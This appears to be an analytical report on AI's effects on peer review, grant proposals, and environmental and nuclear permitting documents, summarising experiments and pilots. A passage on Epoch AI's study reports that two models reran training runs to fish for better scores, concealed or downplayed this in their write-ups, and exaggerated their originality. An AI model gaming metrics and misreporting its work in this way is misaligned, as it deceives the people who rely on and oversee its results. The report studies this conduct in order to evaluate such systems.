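AI can also produce the result itself. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a February 2026 contest in which mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems and the company's Aletheia system solved six within a week. When a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, but the check does not show whether the theorem matters or why it is true. Thang Luong, who led the Aletheia project, expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

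The organisers of STOC write that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding the problem, its field or why it is studied. This worries them because a conference not only selects the best papers but also brings researchers together to learn about each other's work, and a speaker who cannot answer basic questions is of little use to the audience. They also expect more mediocre papers from people who do not know how high the conference's standards are.

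After what they describe as intense debate, the 99 members of the programme committee adopted several rules for 2027 as experiments:

- Each author may appear on at most five submissions.
- Authors' names are visible to reviewers, and every submission is public.
- An author must explain the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers may all use language models, but must disclose how they did so.

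STOC's call for papers exempts light copy-editing from disclosure and requires every listed author to be human.

The STOC committee had expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without the new rules. In November 2026 the public list had 1,665. If three committee members read each paper, every member would have about 50 to read, up from 24 the year before, although outside experts do some of this work. The limit of five papers probably stops a few people from flooding the conference. But if everyone who used to send one paper now sends two, submissions double without anyone reaching the limit. Other conferences have looser limits. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, allows 12 papers per author.

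The video rule is the most interesting because it tests the authors' understanding directly. STOC's instructions allow authors to use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them must appear on screen and present the work. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits. Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours per committee member, which is far less than reading the papers takes.

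An author could still memorise a script that a model wrote, and a recording gives no chance to ask questions. Nihar Shah, an editor at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), tried the more demanding version. According to TMLR's blog, he invited authors to discuss ten submissions that were about to be rejected without review. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work. The result shows that a short conversation can reveal gaps in understanding that the text had not, but because Shah chose papers already facing rejection, it doesn't show how common such gaps are among submissions in general.

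Kusumegi and colleagues warn that if prose stops being informative, editors may rely on authors' reputations and institutions instead, which would undo some of the benefit that AI brings to outsiders. STOC's reviewers could do the same, because they can now see who wrote each paper. The STOC committee argues that people should stand behind their work and that reviewers can avoid conflicts of interest more easily when they know who the authors are. It will announce its decisions on February 1, 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether the rules work or whom they hurt.

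### Finished work and promised work

A paper reports finished work and a proposal only promises it, which limits how much the evidence on papers can tell a funder.

The finding about complex prose probably applies to proposals too, because it concerns how readers interpret text. It may matter more for proposals, since a grant panel has no proof or data to judge instead when style stops being informative. Fabricated citations mean the same thing in a proposal as in a paper, and funders can check for them in the same way. Growth in the number of applications may be easier to contain than growth in paper submissions, because a limit of one application per person, like the ERC's, is stricter than a conference's limit of five or twelve papers.

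Checking for correctness is much harder with proposed experiments. A computer can verify a finished proof, but no program can verify that an experiment will work. Google DeepMind gives an example from Gary Peltz of Stanford University, who was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two from the literature and his own experience, and the company's Co-Scientist system picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the system's three blocked the scarring. A panel reading proposals for the five drugs beforehand would have had good reason to trust the expert's choices. This is a single case, chosen by the company that built the system, but only laboratory tests could have shown which drugs worked.

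A talk or an interview to check understanding is more relevant to a grant than to a paper, even though STOC introduced its video for papers. A correct proof still establishes a theorem that other people can study, even if the person who submitted it does not understand it. Someone who wins a grant has to carry out the plan, so she needs to understand it well enough to notice when a reagent has gone off or a control has failed, and to change course when the first results make no sense.

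A wrong rejection also does more harm in grant review than in peer review, because a good paper that STOC rejects stays on arXiv, where anyone can read and use it.

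## Experiments comparing AI-written and human-written proposals

Application counts and word frequencies leave AI's effects uncertain, however much data researchers collect, because people who use AI may differ from people who don't. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide which proposals AI writes. But to learn whether AI raises scores more than it raises the value of the work, researchers also have to carry out the proposals and evaluate the results. A team at Stanford University did this in a pair of studies.

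### Scores for ideas on paper

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, to write one project proposal each. The researchers chose from seven topics, such as making language models more truthful or better at coding, and had ten days to propose a new way of prompting the models. They spent 5.5 hours on average.

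The AI proposals came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from mid-2024. For each topic, the system looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas, discarded near-duplicates and ranked the rest. The AI and human proposals followed the same template, which asked for a problem, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback. A language model then rewrote all of them in one style so that reviewers would judge the ideas rather than the prose.

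The team collected 298 reviews from 79 experts who did not know which proposals came from AI. On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas averaged 4.84. This difference held up in every test the team ran. The AI ideas also seemed more exciting to the reviewers. They scored slightly lower for feasibility and slightly higher overall, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

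The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but only weakly with their scores for feasibility (0.10). A proposal could therefore score well overall even if it would be hard to carry out.

The human writers may not have submitted their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought up their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their own past ideas, which is close to the middle. Someone applying for a real grant would normally propose a better idea.

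### Results after people carried out the ideas

In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to turn these proposals into finished projects. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether a person or a model had come up with it. Nineteen got human ideas and 24 got AI ideas. They had three months, worked 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper on the results. They could adjust the details of the experiments but not the core method.

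Another 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code. The table shows the average scores out of ten for the same 43 ideas before and after they were carried out. The changes were calculated from unrounded scores.

| Criterion | Human ideas, before → after | Change | AI ideas, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
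| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four criteria before anyone tried them and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell more than the human ideas' scores did, and the difference is statistically significant. The human ideas' final lead is not significant when each idea counts once, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage but not that they were worse.

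This study is the most direct test so far of whether AI improves a proposal's scores without improving the work. Similar experts scored each idea twice on the same scale, first as a proposal and then after researchers had carried it out. The team assigned ideas at random, so the better researchers could not choose the better ideas. The result fits Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target.

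The reviews help explain the drop. Experts who read the proposals often assumed that the methods would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished papers could see that the methods often hadn't beaten simpler ones. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

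Some AI proposals had also earned credit for promising expensive work that researchers later dropped. One planned to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's output, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used an automatic score instead, and a later reviewer criticised this. Researchers dropped human evaluations in this way from six of the AI ideas and none of the human-written ones. Excluding those six did not change the study's conclusions, so over-promising explains only a small part of the gap.

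### How far the result can be trusted

Some of the drop is probably due to chance. The 24 AI ideas in the follow-up had averaged 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all AI ideas in the first study. The random draw seems to have included AI ideas with generous reviews, which new reviewers would probably have scored lower anyway. The human ideas drawn had scored slightly below the human average. If both groups had started from their averages in the first study, the AI ideas would have lost about 1.4 points and the human ideas about 0.3. The gap between the two drops would then be about 1.1 points instead of 1.8, which is still large.

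People working on AI ideas also spent fewer hours, 94 on average compared with 113 for those working on human ideas. This probably matters less, since reviewers found the code equally good and the two groups equally faithful to the original ideas.

The narrow subject is a bigger limitation. All the projects were about prompting language models, and one person could finish each in three months. Reviewers of a proposal for a clinical trial or a telescope have other things to judge, including whether the team has done similar work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also more than two years old. In these studies the model supplied the idea itself, whereas many applicants have their own idea and want help writing it up.

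### Newer models on whole projects

Two 2026 studies gave newer models a research question and had them do the whole project. Both show what can happen after a model writes a plausible plan, though neither compared AI proposals with human ones.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing time for experiments. The researchers behind the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

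The agents did all the engineering, surveyed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were much like those the human authors had started with, so a proposal based on them might have looked as good as the humans' own. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewing tools criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research.

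The graders knew AI had written the papers and had their own view of how to answer the question, so they may have been harsh. Two papers are also a very small sample. However, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft either, and a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a narrower task set by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 made no real improvement.

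Both models overstated what they had done. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol did not mention them. Both also exaggerated how original their methods were. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the models' research carefully.

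A reader of Sol's write-up could not have discovered the extra training runs. Grant panels face the same problem, because many proposals include preliminary results that the panel can't rerun.

But AI write-ups don't always exaggerate. Kirgis and colleagues checked their agents' code and records and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped their more marketable claims and hedged so heavily that a grader complained he could hardly tell what they had found. The tasks may explain the difference. Epoch AI's models had a numerical target to beat, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had an open question and received steady criticism.

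Epoch AI later tested two newer models. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it had probably encountered the human method in training and reused part of it without attribution. This makes it hard to judge how much newer models have improved at coming up with their own ideas. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast and plan to repeat the test.

### When a person supplies the idea

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing AI drafting for applicants who already have an idea.

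Experts wrote the title, background and goal for eight real research projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan without AI. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote another plan from the same starting point. The AI plans were unedited first answers from mid-2025 versions of the models. Four senior physicists then scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

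The human plans averaged 3.52 and the AI plans 3.51. The averages for individual criteria differ a little more:

| Criterion | Human plans | AI plans |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | 3.69 | 3.77 |
| Resources and tools | 3.38 | 3.55 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risk | 3.31 | 3.24 |
| Suitability of the methods | 3.72 | 3.46 |

The AI-written proposals did slightly better than the human-written ones on the two criteria that depend most on complete and tidy writing, and slightly worse on the two that depend most on knowing the science. This is consistent with AI improving a proposal's presentation more than its scientific content, but the evidence is weak because the differences were small, there were only eight projects, and reviewers often disagreed.

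The reviewers preferred the human plan for five of the eight projects. The AI plans compared best where the human plan was poor, above all in a project on black holes whose human plan scored only 2.4. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and AI's lead over it. The strength of that correlation partly reflects how the lead is calculated, as the AI plan's score minus the human plan's. If the AI plans all scored about 3.5, the lead would shrink as the human plan's score rose.

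Still, AI-written proposals that consistently scored 3.5 would matter to a funder. Applicants who would have scored 2.4 could get an average score with one prompt, while those with strong plans would gain little or nothing. Scores would then bunch together, much as they seem to have done in the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

Nobody carried out these plans, so the study can't show whether an AI-written plan that scored 3.5 would work as well as a human-written plan with the same score. The study also compared people working alone with models working alone, but most applicants who use AI will combine the two. A physicist who corrects a model's timeline, for example, might produce a better plan than either would alone.

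### Can reviewers recognise AI-written proposals?

The four physicists also guessed whether a human or an AI had written each plan. They correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Their individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%.

That is too inaccurate to justify accusing anyone. If AI wrote 20 of 100 applications and reviewers did as well as these physicists, they would flag about 16 of the AI-written applications and 22 of the 80 written by people. More than half of the applicants they suspected would be innocent.

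The physicists suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", had five neat steps, cited nothing or gave its timeline in round numbers. They took specific citations, the word "we" and lab slang such as "donuts" as signs of a human writer. They often disagreed about what a feature meant, and one reviewer guessed that a plan was AI-written because they had already labelled two others as human.

An applicant could remove most of these clues in a few minutes by adding some references and an odd number of weeks. In a small test for the 2024 study, Si and colleagues found that once a language model had rewritten all the proposals in one style, experts did no better than chance at telling which ones came from AI. If most applicants have a model edit their text, including those who wrote the first draft themselves, reviewers will probably find it even harder to tell who used AI for what.

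### Better texts that resemble each other

A funder also cares about the whole set of projects it supports. Ten good proposals are less useful to it if they all describe the same experiment, and a reviewer who reads one proposal at a time may not notice the repetition.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked people to write short stories and gave some of them ideas from a language model. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained most. But those stories were more similar to each other. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI while readers as a group get less variety.

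Later work found the same thing in other tasks. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI at work, describes a reanalysis of an experiment in which people thought up new toys. Only 6% of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those produced without it. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in which human-written essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4 essays did.

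The Stanford team found that the model repeated itself when they were building their proposal-writing system. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated on each topic were distinct, even though the team kept giving the model the titles of its earlier ideas and telling it not to repeat them.

The damage from such a limit depends on how many people use the same model. Suppose a model can produce 200 different ideas on a topic and gives each applicant one at random. A hundred applicants would then submit about 79 different ideas. A thousand applicants would submit about 199, so about four out of five proposals would repeat an idea already submitted. The actual number of different ideas would be lower in both cases, because models favour some ideas over others.

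Real applicants give AI different prompts and draw on their own data, equipment and half-finished projects, which should make their proposals differ. This may be why Qian and colleagues found only a modest link between AI text and similarity to earlier awards in real US proposals.

### Who has the idea first

Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, tested whether the loss of variety comes from AI's ideas or from its wording. They asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors and briefly explain them. Some worked alone, some got AI suggestions for both the metaphor and the explanation, and others wrote their own metaphor and used AI only to explain it.

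The table shows how similar the metaphors in each group were, on a scale where a higher number means less variety.

| Writers | No AI | AI suggested the metaphor | AI only helped explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Dong and Yakura found that metaphors became more alike when AI suggested them. When people came up with their own metaphors, AI help with the explanation had no detectable effect on the variety of the metaphors, but it did make the metaphors and explanations, taken together, more alike.

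Non-native speakers working alone produced more varied metaphors than native speakers did. With AI suggestions, the two groups no longer differed detectably. If the same is true of research proposals, a funder could lose more variety when non-native speakers use AI to choose their topics than when they use it to correct their English. It is far from certain that the finding applies to proposals, because a metaphor takes a minute to write and a research plan can take months.

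Independent raters gave higher creativity scores to people who used AI's ideas. As with the short stories, using these ideas helped individuals but reduced variety.

### Changing the prompt, the model or the reward

Dong and Yakura tested whether telling models to write as different people restores variety. They gave three models the backgrounds of their real participants, including age, education and first language. Every set of metaphors from the models was less varied than every human set, including the human set for which AI had supplied the ideas. The best model's metaphors were about 75% as varied as those from people working alone.

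Having the models work in other languages and translate the results helped, but not enough. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, also helped until the text began to break down. At the highest setting, one word in seven from GPT-4o mini was gibberish.

The type of model seems to matter more for scientific ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI ideas based on their own papers. Models that answer immediately produced a narrow set of similar ideas, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, covered a wider range. Asking a model to play a particular scientist or giving it related papers made little difference. The older experiments mostly used models without reasoning, so they may overstate how similar current models' ideas are.

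The same study found that scientists gave higher ratings to ideas that resembled their own and preferred ideas that were probably true over new ones. Reviewers with these preferences would narrow the range of projects a funder supports even if the applications were varied.

Funders may have more control over what they reward. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two randomised trials in which people could use AI for creative writing. Participants rewarded for being original compared with their peers produced more varied writing than those rewarded for quality alone. They still used AI but copied less of its text word for word.

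A grant panel could score how much each proposal differs from the others in the same call. This would give applicants a reason to look for unusual topics, though some would only describe a common topic in an unusual way.

### No randomised study of real grant applications

No published study appears to have randomly assigned real grant applicants to write with or without AI. The existing experiments used short proposals, paid volunteers or creative tasks, and no participant's laboratory depended on the results.

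A funder could run such a study by offering a good drafting tool to a random half of its applicants. It couldn't stop the other half from using ChatGPT, so the comparison would probably understate the effect of AI. It could also ask applicants for permission to have a model redraft their submitted proposals, then send the original to one panel and the new version to another. Because the project would be the same, any difference in scores would come from the drafting, chance or differences between the panels.

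Measuring the value of the research would be harder. With 400 applicants and a 20% success rate, the funder would have about 80 projects to follow, or 40 from each half. The Stanford study had 43 projects in total, too few to tell whether the human or the AI ideas turned out better.

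## Tests and pilots of AI drafting in environmental review and licensing

Tests of AI drafting in environmental review compare a draft with a standard, because environmental impact statements don't compete with each other. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, built the main test, DraftNEPABench, with OpenAI. Another government laboratory has run a small pilot on nuclear safety documents. In both cases, AI wrote useful first drafts from good source material, but neither project measured whether reviewers understood the affected environment or the reactor better as a result.

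### How DraftNEPABench works

*DraftNEPABench* (Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) describes 102 tasks in which an AI system must write one piece of an environmental impact statement that an agency has already published. The 22 statements cover projects such as geothermal development, ecosystem restoration and the disposal of mine waste. Nineteen experts with experience drafting such statements wrote the tasks and the grading sheets. On average, a piece is about 1,300 words long and draws on six references.

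One task is to write five paragraphs on land use and scenery at Los Alamos National Laboratory for a statement on disposing of surplus plutonium. The instructions list the references and require the second paragraph to describe the geology, the vegetation and what the public can see of the site, including its lights at night. Six of the nine grading criteria concern facts and definitions, such as the acreage of two technical areas, and the other three cover structure, references and style.

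Graders score each draft from 1 (missing, irrelevant or seriously flawed) to 5 (fully correct and complete), with 3 meaning partially correct. The tasks have more than 350 criteria in total, which Acharya and colleagues sort into structure, clarity, accuracy and references.

They tested three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. These programs are built to write software but can also plan and revise other documents. Each agent wrote five drafts for each task without human help. The three language models that powered the agents then graded all the drafts against the published text. Because AI graders may miss the same problems as the agents, the experts also graded drafts for 25 of the tasks, without knowing which agent wrote each one.

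### Scores

| Agent | Overall, AI graders | Accuracy, AI graders | Overall, experts | Accuracy, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.75 | 3.47 | 4.10 | 4.12 |
| Codex CLI | 3.27 | 2.92 | 3.19 | 3.06 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.90 | 2.62 | 3.43 | 3.30 |

The AI graders scored every agent highest on clarity, between 3.90 and 4.54, and much lower on accuracy. The experts' scores showed a smaller gap between the two, and no gap for Claude Code.

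The experts' scores are probably a little generous because the experts saw only the best of each agent's five drafts, as chosen by the AI graders, and graded tasks they had written themselves. As a check, Acharya and colleagues had outside experts grade 33 drafts. These experts gave similar scores overall but were stricter on accuracy. An agency could also produce five drafts and keep the best, since the agents averaged 8 to 14 minutes per draft.

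The AI graders and the experts agreed that Claude Code was best but disagreed about second place. On a typical draft, an AI grader's score differed from the expert's by 0.5 to 0.9 points. That may be accurate enough to compare agents over a hundred tasks, but an agency could not rely on an AI grader's score to approve a particular draft.

In several cases, the experts thought Claude Code's text was as good as the published section or better, but it tended to be wordy, which is a problem because NEPA documents have page limits. They thought some of Codex CLI's drafts would have taken longer to fix than to write from scratch, and that Gemini CLI often used generic language and was imprecise about places. The agents were most reliable on simple descriptions of existing conditions, such as air quality, and less consistent when a section had to combine data from many sources or make a judgement.

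The agents did no worse on sections that the experts had rated as more work for a person. Acharya and colleagues suggest that these tasks may have more structure and clearer constraints, which help an agent.

Planning and revising also raised scores substantially. The same language models scored only 2.2 to 2.4 overall when they were just given passages that a search program had picked out. All the models date from 2025, so current agents would probably score higher.

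### What the grades leave out

The experts gave the agents the references behind each published section and told them what to cover. In a real review, somebody has to decide which effects matter, which studies to trust and which new ones to commission. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that the benchmark covers well-specified tasks with the relevant context available. It also warns that models may not point out incomplete, inconsistent or outdated sources unless told to.

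The grades don't measure the quality of the fieldwork either. If a consultant looked for frogs in the wrong month, a draft that reported the survey faithfully could still get a 5. They also don't measure whether predictions were accurate, because the graders compared each draft with the published statement, not with what later happened at the site. If that statement wrongly predicted that a fish run would survive, a draft that repeated the mistake would score well.

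Only one of the 102 tasks is about alternatives to the project and three are about mitigation, compared with 14 on biological resources and nine on water. Acharya and colleagues included few sections on alternatives and mitigation because these depend heavily on input from the agency and the applicant. The benchmark is therefore of little use to an official who wants to know whether AI can help decide, for example, if a power line should go around a marsh. Acharya and colleagues also acknowledge that their criteria do not fully measure whether a section would hold up in court.

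Another reason for caution is that the original statements are public. The models may have read them in training, and the agents could have found them on the web, neither of which would be possible for a new project, which has no finished statement. Acharya and colleagues do not describe a check for this.

### How much time AI could save

OpenAI reports that the 19 experts estimated coding agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time. Acharya and colleagues timed the agents but did not test this estimate by timing people working with and without them. If five hours is 15% of the drafting time, a subsection takes about 33 hours, and the expert would still have about 28 hours of work to do.

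The effect on a whole project would be smaller. If drafting takes a third of a three-year review, cutting drafting time by 15% would shorten the review by 5%, or about eight weeks, and by less if people draft while fieldwork is under way. OpenAI expects average approval times for infrastructure to eventually fall "from months to weeks", which would require much more than faster drafting.

Drafting may not be the main source of delay. Bagley (2026), in *The Costs of Federal Permitting*, reviews the evidence and finds that federal permitting is a substantial drag on construction. He concludes that most of the cost comes from what agencies and developers do to avoid losing in court, such as making reviews "bulletproof". AI could make this defensive writing cheaper, but it could also lead agencies to produce more of it, especially in appendices, which don't count towards the page limits. The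 December 2026 law restricts what courts can do about a faulty review, so it may reduce defensive work more than any drafting tool would.

Faster drafting of impact statements would make no difference to most energy projects, because 91% of energy-related federal actions receive only a categorical exclusion, according to Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026). It could still matter for big projects, since larger solar projects were more likely than small ones to get closer scrutiny. The same analysis linked the page limits that Congress set in 2023 to a modest reduction in the length of energy impact statements.

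### Who drafts and who checks

DraftNEPABench is part of PermitAI, a Department of Energy-funded programme at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. PermitAI began as a pilot project to collect past NEPA documents in one place. Its SearchNEPA tool now lets federal reviewers search more than 140,000 documents by asking questions in ordinary language. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026), the team also plans search functions that would help companies and the public prepare the documents they submit.

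So far, the clearest instructions on human oversight apply to agencies. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum launched an AI initiative for his department on September 30, 2025 (Richards 2025, *Burgum launches AI initiative at Interior Department*). According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, Burgum's order covers permitting and credits AI with already streamlining environmental reviews. The order tells staff to make sure the department keeps "oversight and accountability" and requires a "human-in-the-loop". In *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan*, McMaster (2025), the department's chief AI officer, also promises "meaningful human oversight" and the ability to intervene.

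These phrases are vague enough that the human in the loop could be an ecologist who checks every figure against its source or a manager who skims a summary and approves it. A stricter rule would specify who has to check what and require a record of the check. The department could probably add such a rule quickly, because it now keeps most of its NEPA procedures outside its formal regulations (Department of the Interior, *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, 2026).

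The effectiveness of oversight depends on who writes the document. When agency staff use AI, the order applies to them directly, and they can open the underlying studies. But the agency then judges a document it wrote, so an independent check has to come from other agencies or public comments.

When a company that wants a permit drafts the statement itself, the order governs only the Interior staff who evaluate it. They may not know which passages a model wrote, and the company benefits from a favourable reading of the data. Acharya and colleagues expect project sponsors to draft statements more often.

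If the company hires a consultant, there may be several people between the field biologist and the agency official. She might send her notes to a colleague who has a model write the wildlife chapter, and the company and the agency might not find out whether she read it. Human oversight at the agency would then consist of an official reading a finished chapter about a place they have never seen.

Beveridge & Diamond advises companies to make sure that agencies document and supervise their use of AI, since opponents may raise it in court. The firm also notes that agencies are cutting staff while trying to speed up reviews. This will leave fewer people to check the AI's work.

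### Drafting nuclear safety documents

A nuclear safety analysis has to show that a plant can operate without endangering people, and a wrong number in it can be serious. In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would use Microsoft's AI to help write these analyses. The results of its first detailed test came out in February 2026.

In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a Microsoft tool to write one chapter of a safety analysis, which described in general terms the plant, its site and the argument for its safety. The plant was a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside a real test building that can hold reactors of up to 20 megawatts. The chapter followed the format for the Department of Energy's own approval of test reactors, whereas commercial plants need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission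 (NRC).

Nuclear safety analysts who read the AI-drafted chapter judged it an acceptable first draft and estimated that it would cut the document's writing time by about half. Nobody timed the work, and there was no human-written chapter in the same format to compare it with. The saving would still be impressive because the people who set up the tool were not nuclear safety specialists.

The analysts also found serious errors. The draft gave the reactor features of other designs, such as a system that uses boric acid to control the nuclear reaction. It mentioned an output of 600 megawatts, 30 times what the building can hold. Some passages were leftover instructions or conversations between the tool's AI agents. In another part of the study, the tool gave the containment building's leak limit as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second instead of the 5,500 in the design document. A reader who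 didn't check that document could easily miss the error.

The tool also filled gaps with plausible details. One setting controls how closely a source passage must match the request before the tool uses it. With a loose setting, the tool described decontamination facilities and secondary control centres. Many nuclear sites have these, but the documents for this site did not clearly show that it did.

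Some of these problems came from old technology. The government's secure cloud limited the laboratory to GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, and the tool could not read tables or images in the design documents. Sinha Roy and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same instructions for one section, and both got the leak limit right. On a five-point scale covering facts, technical detail, completeness and citations, Claude averaged 5, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3 and the Microsoft tool averaged 2.5. The laboratory plans to use AI drafting next on a real test facility called LOTUS.

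Department of Energy (2026) reports that, in a second pilot, a tool from the company Everstar turned a finished safety analysis for the same type of hypothetical reactor into 208 pages in the style of an NRC application. The tool took one day, compared with four to six weeks for a team of people, and it listed information that a real application would still need. An expert judged the result to be rigorous. But the one day does not include the expert's check, and much of the safety reasoning was already in the original analysis. The project team was still developing a standard way to grade the tool's work.

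The NRC also uses AI, and its chief data officer credits the technology with faster reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Faster reviews don't show how much the NRC should trust an application that AI wrote. Sinha Roy and colleagues note that the nuclear field has no objective standard for grading AI-written documents. They suggest learning from other regulators that have begun to set out how to use AI responsibly, including the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews drug applications.

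### Is drafting part of the analysis?

Supporters of these tools see drafting mostly as a chore that keeps experts from more valuable work. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory argues that AI can free experts for complex analysis and careful review. Much of an impact statement is routine, such as the definition of land use or a summary of a county's economy, and formatting references takes a biologist's time away from studying the wetland. Delay also does harm when the project is a power line that would connect a wind farm. Supporters don't propose leaving the writing to AI alone. Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft, US national lab tap AI to speed up nuclear power permitting* (2025) quotes a description of the Microsoft tool as "created for human refinement".

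Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, reject this view for nuclear power. They argue that licensing is meant to help people understand how safe a plant is, explore trade-offs between designs and explain why the plant is safe. They write that using AI to produce the documents does not achieve this, and that even a tiny mistake could be catastrophic. They also worry that giving AI models sensitive nuclear data could help nuclear weapons spread. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the federal government to prohibit all use of generative AI in nuclear permitting.

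Their argument is strongest if people notice problems while they write. The Idaho study contains a possible example in a passage from Claude, which got full marks for technical detail. The passage describes a system that shuts down the reactor when two of four channels detect a problem, but then describes only three channels. There may be a fourth channel elsewhere, or the design documents may be inconsistent. An engineer who had to explain the system in her own words would have had a good reason to find out which, but an editor might see no reason to question a fluent paragraph with precise citations.

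Something similar can happen in environmental review. An ecologist who walked a pipeline's route may remember a spring that is not on any map. She will probably mention it if she writes the water chapter herself, but if she is given a finished chapter to correct, she may fix the existing sentences and never think of the spring.

However, the analysts in Idaho noticed the boric acid and the 600 megawatts even though they had not written the chapter. Those errors were glaring, and the study did not measure how many others the analysts missed. AI can also help with checking. A person who writes one chapter of a 300-page statement rarely compares its figures with those in every other chapter, but a program can do this in minutes. Everstar's tool reported gaps in the documents it received. A complete ban would also rule out using AI for checking.

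The risk of losing insight by drafting with AI probably differs from section to section. A standard description of air quality is unlikely to lose much. The risk is greater for a comparison of routes or an argument that a reactor will shut down safely, where working out what to write is a large part of the analysis. The benefit for experts also depends on how the hours they save are used. If an agency cuts staff hours by the amount saved, faster drafting leaves no extra time for analysis.

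### Evidence that could settle the dispute

An agency could test the critics' claim by planting problems in source documents. For example, two reports might give different flows for the same stream, or a bird survey might have taken place after the birds had migrated. The agency would randomly assign analysts to three groups. The first would write the section without AI, the second would edit an AI draft, and the third would write without AI and then use it to look for inconsistencies. The agency would record how many of the planted problems each group reported and how many hours it spent, including time spent checking.

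Such a study need not be very large. Suppose analysts who write by hand find 60% of the problems and those who edit AI drafts find 45%. With ten problems per analyst, about 17 analysts in each group would give the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more analysts if some are much more careful than others. For comparison, DraftNEPABench involved 19 experts.

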